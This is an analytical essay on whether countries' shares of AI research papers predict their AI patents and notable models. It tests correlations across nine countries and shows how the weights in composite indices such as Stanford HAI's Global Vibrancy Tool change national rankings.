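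Even these two results may be due to chance. Twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average, and if the tests were independent, two or more would occur about 12% of the time. Hung notes that a standard correction for running 12 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which neither result meets. Each series also has only 26 yearly values, and a rise in one country's share lowers the others'. The missing Chinese journals could create further false patterns.

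More importantly, both sides of the equation are shares of papers. Testing premise 5 would require replacing C with a measure of capability and U with the same country's past papers. Hung calls papers a leading indicator of technological capability in the introduction, but acknowledges in the conclusion that the study doesn't examine that link. Examining it would be difficult. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models begins in 2023, so it provides only a few yearly values. Its list of notable models goes back much further, but some models are on it because their papers are highly cited, so a test using the list would partly use papers to predict papers.

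### Papers, patents and models in nine countries

Comparing countries doesn't require a long time series. Nine countries have figures for papers in Hung's data and for patents in Stanford HAI's. For six of them, the patent totals below are approximate, calculated by multiplying the patents per person in Stanford HAI's chapter by population. The model figures come from the chapter's first version. Its chart doesn't list India, Japan or Singapore, so their zeros are inferred.

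| Country | Share of AI papers, 2025 | AI patents granted, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35.9% | 97,990 | 30 |
| United States | 12.0% | 15,920 | 50 |
| India | 9.8% | 530 | 0 |
| Japan | 3.1% | about 5,300 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3.0% | about 7,400 | 5 |
| Germany | 2.8% | about 1,100 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% | about 420 | 1 |
| France | 1.7% | about 420 | 1 |
| Singapore | 0.9% | about 80 | 0 |

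A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reverse order. Across nine countries, the rank correlation with notable models is 0.46 for papers and 0.62 for patents. Both are below the roughly 0.7 needed, with so few countries, to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance.

The positive correlation between paper and model counts depends entirely on China and the United States. Without them, it is −0.18, which is effectively no relationship. Paper counts do separate the two countries that produce many models from the seven that produce few or none, but so would the size of their economies.

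Anyone forecasting the 2025 results would have had to use older papers. Ranking the nine countries by their share of papers in 2015 lowers the correlation with 2025 models to 0.33. South Korea was eighth in papers in 2015 and third in models in 2025. Five models could all come from one or two companies, so this is weak evidence against the counts, but it doesn't support premise 5 either.

### How weights change a composite index

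Some analysts combine papers with other measures in a single index, so the ranking depends on the weight each measure gets. A simple example would use only two measures, Hung's figures for each country's share of papers and the number of notable models in the table above. The leading country on each measure would get 100 points, and the others would get points in proportion.

| Weight on papers | United States | China | South Korea | India |
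|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 83 | 70 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 67 | 80 | 9.2 | 13.7 |

India overtakes South Korea when papers get more than 34% of the weight, and China overtakes the United States at about 38%. The data provide no basis for choosing between a weight of 25% and one of 50%.

The best-known index of this kind is Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*. Its default weights reflect the AI Index team's judgement of what matters, and users can change them. Its methodology paper, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), describes how the tool groups indicators such as papers into broader "pillars". The tool uses 23 indicators, so papers count for less than in the example above. The United States leads by a wide margin. The Indian news site AI Spectrum India attributes China's second place to its papers, patents and citations.

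Changes in method have had large effects further down the ranking. The 2024 edition had 42 indicators, and Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* put Britain third and India fourth, with data up to 2023. The 2025 edition cut the indicators to 23 and recalculated earlier years. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* puts India third for 2024, up from a recalculated seventh for 2023. Britain's recalculated place for 2023 is sixth, so the change in method lowered both countries by three places for the same year. An Indian minister could announce a rise of four places, although India had moved up only one since the ranking published a year earlier.

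Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025 includes only seven countries and territories, four of them with a single model. Seven is far too few to estimate weights for 23 indicators by checking which ones best predicted later success.
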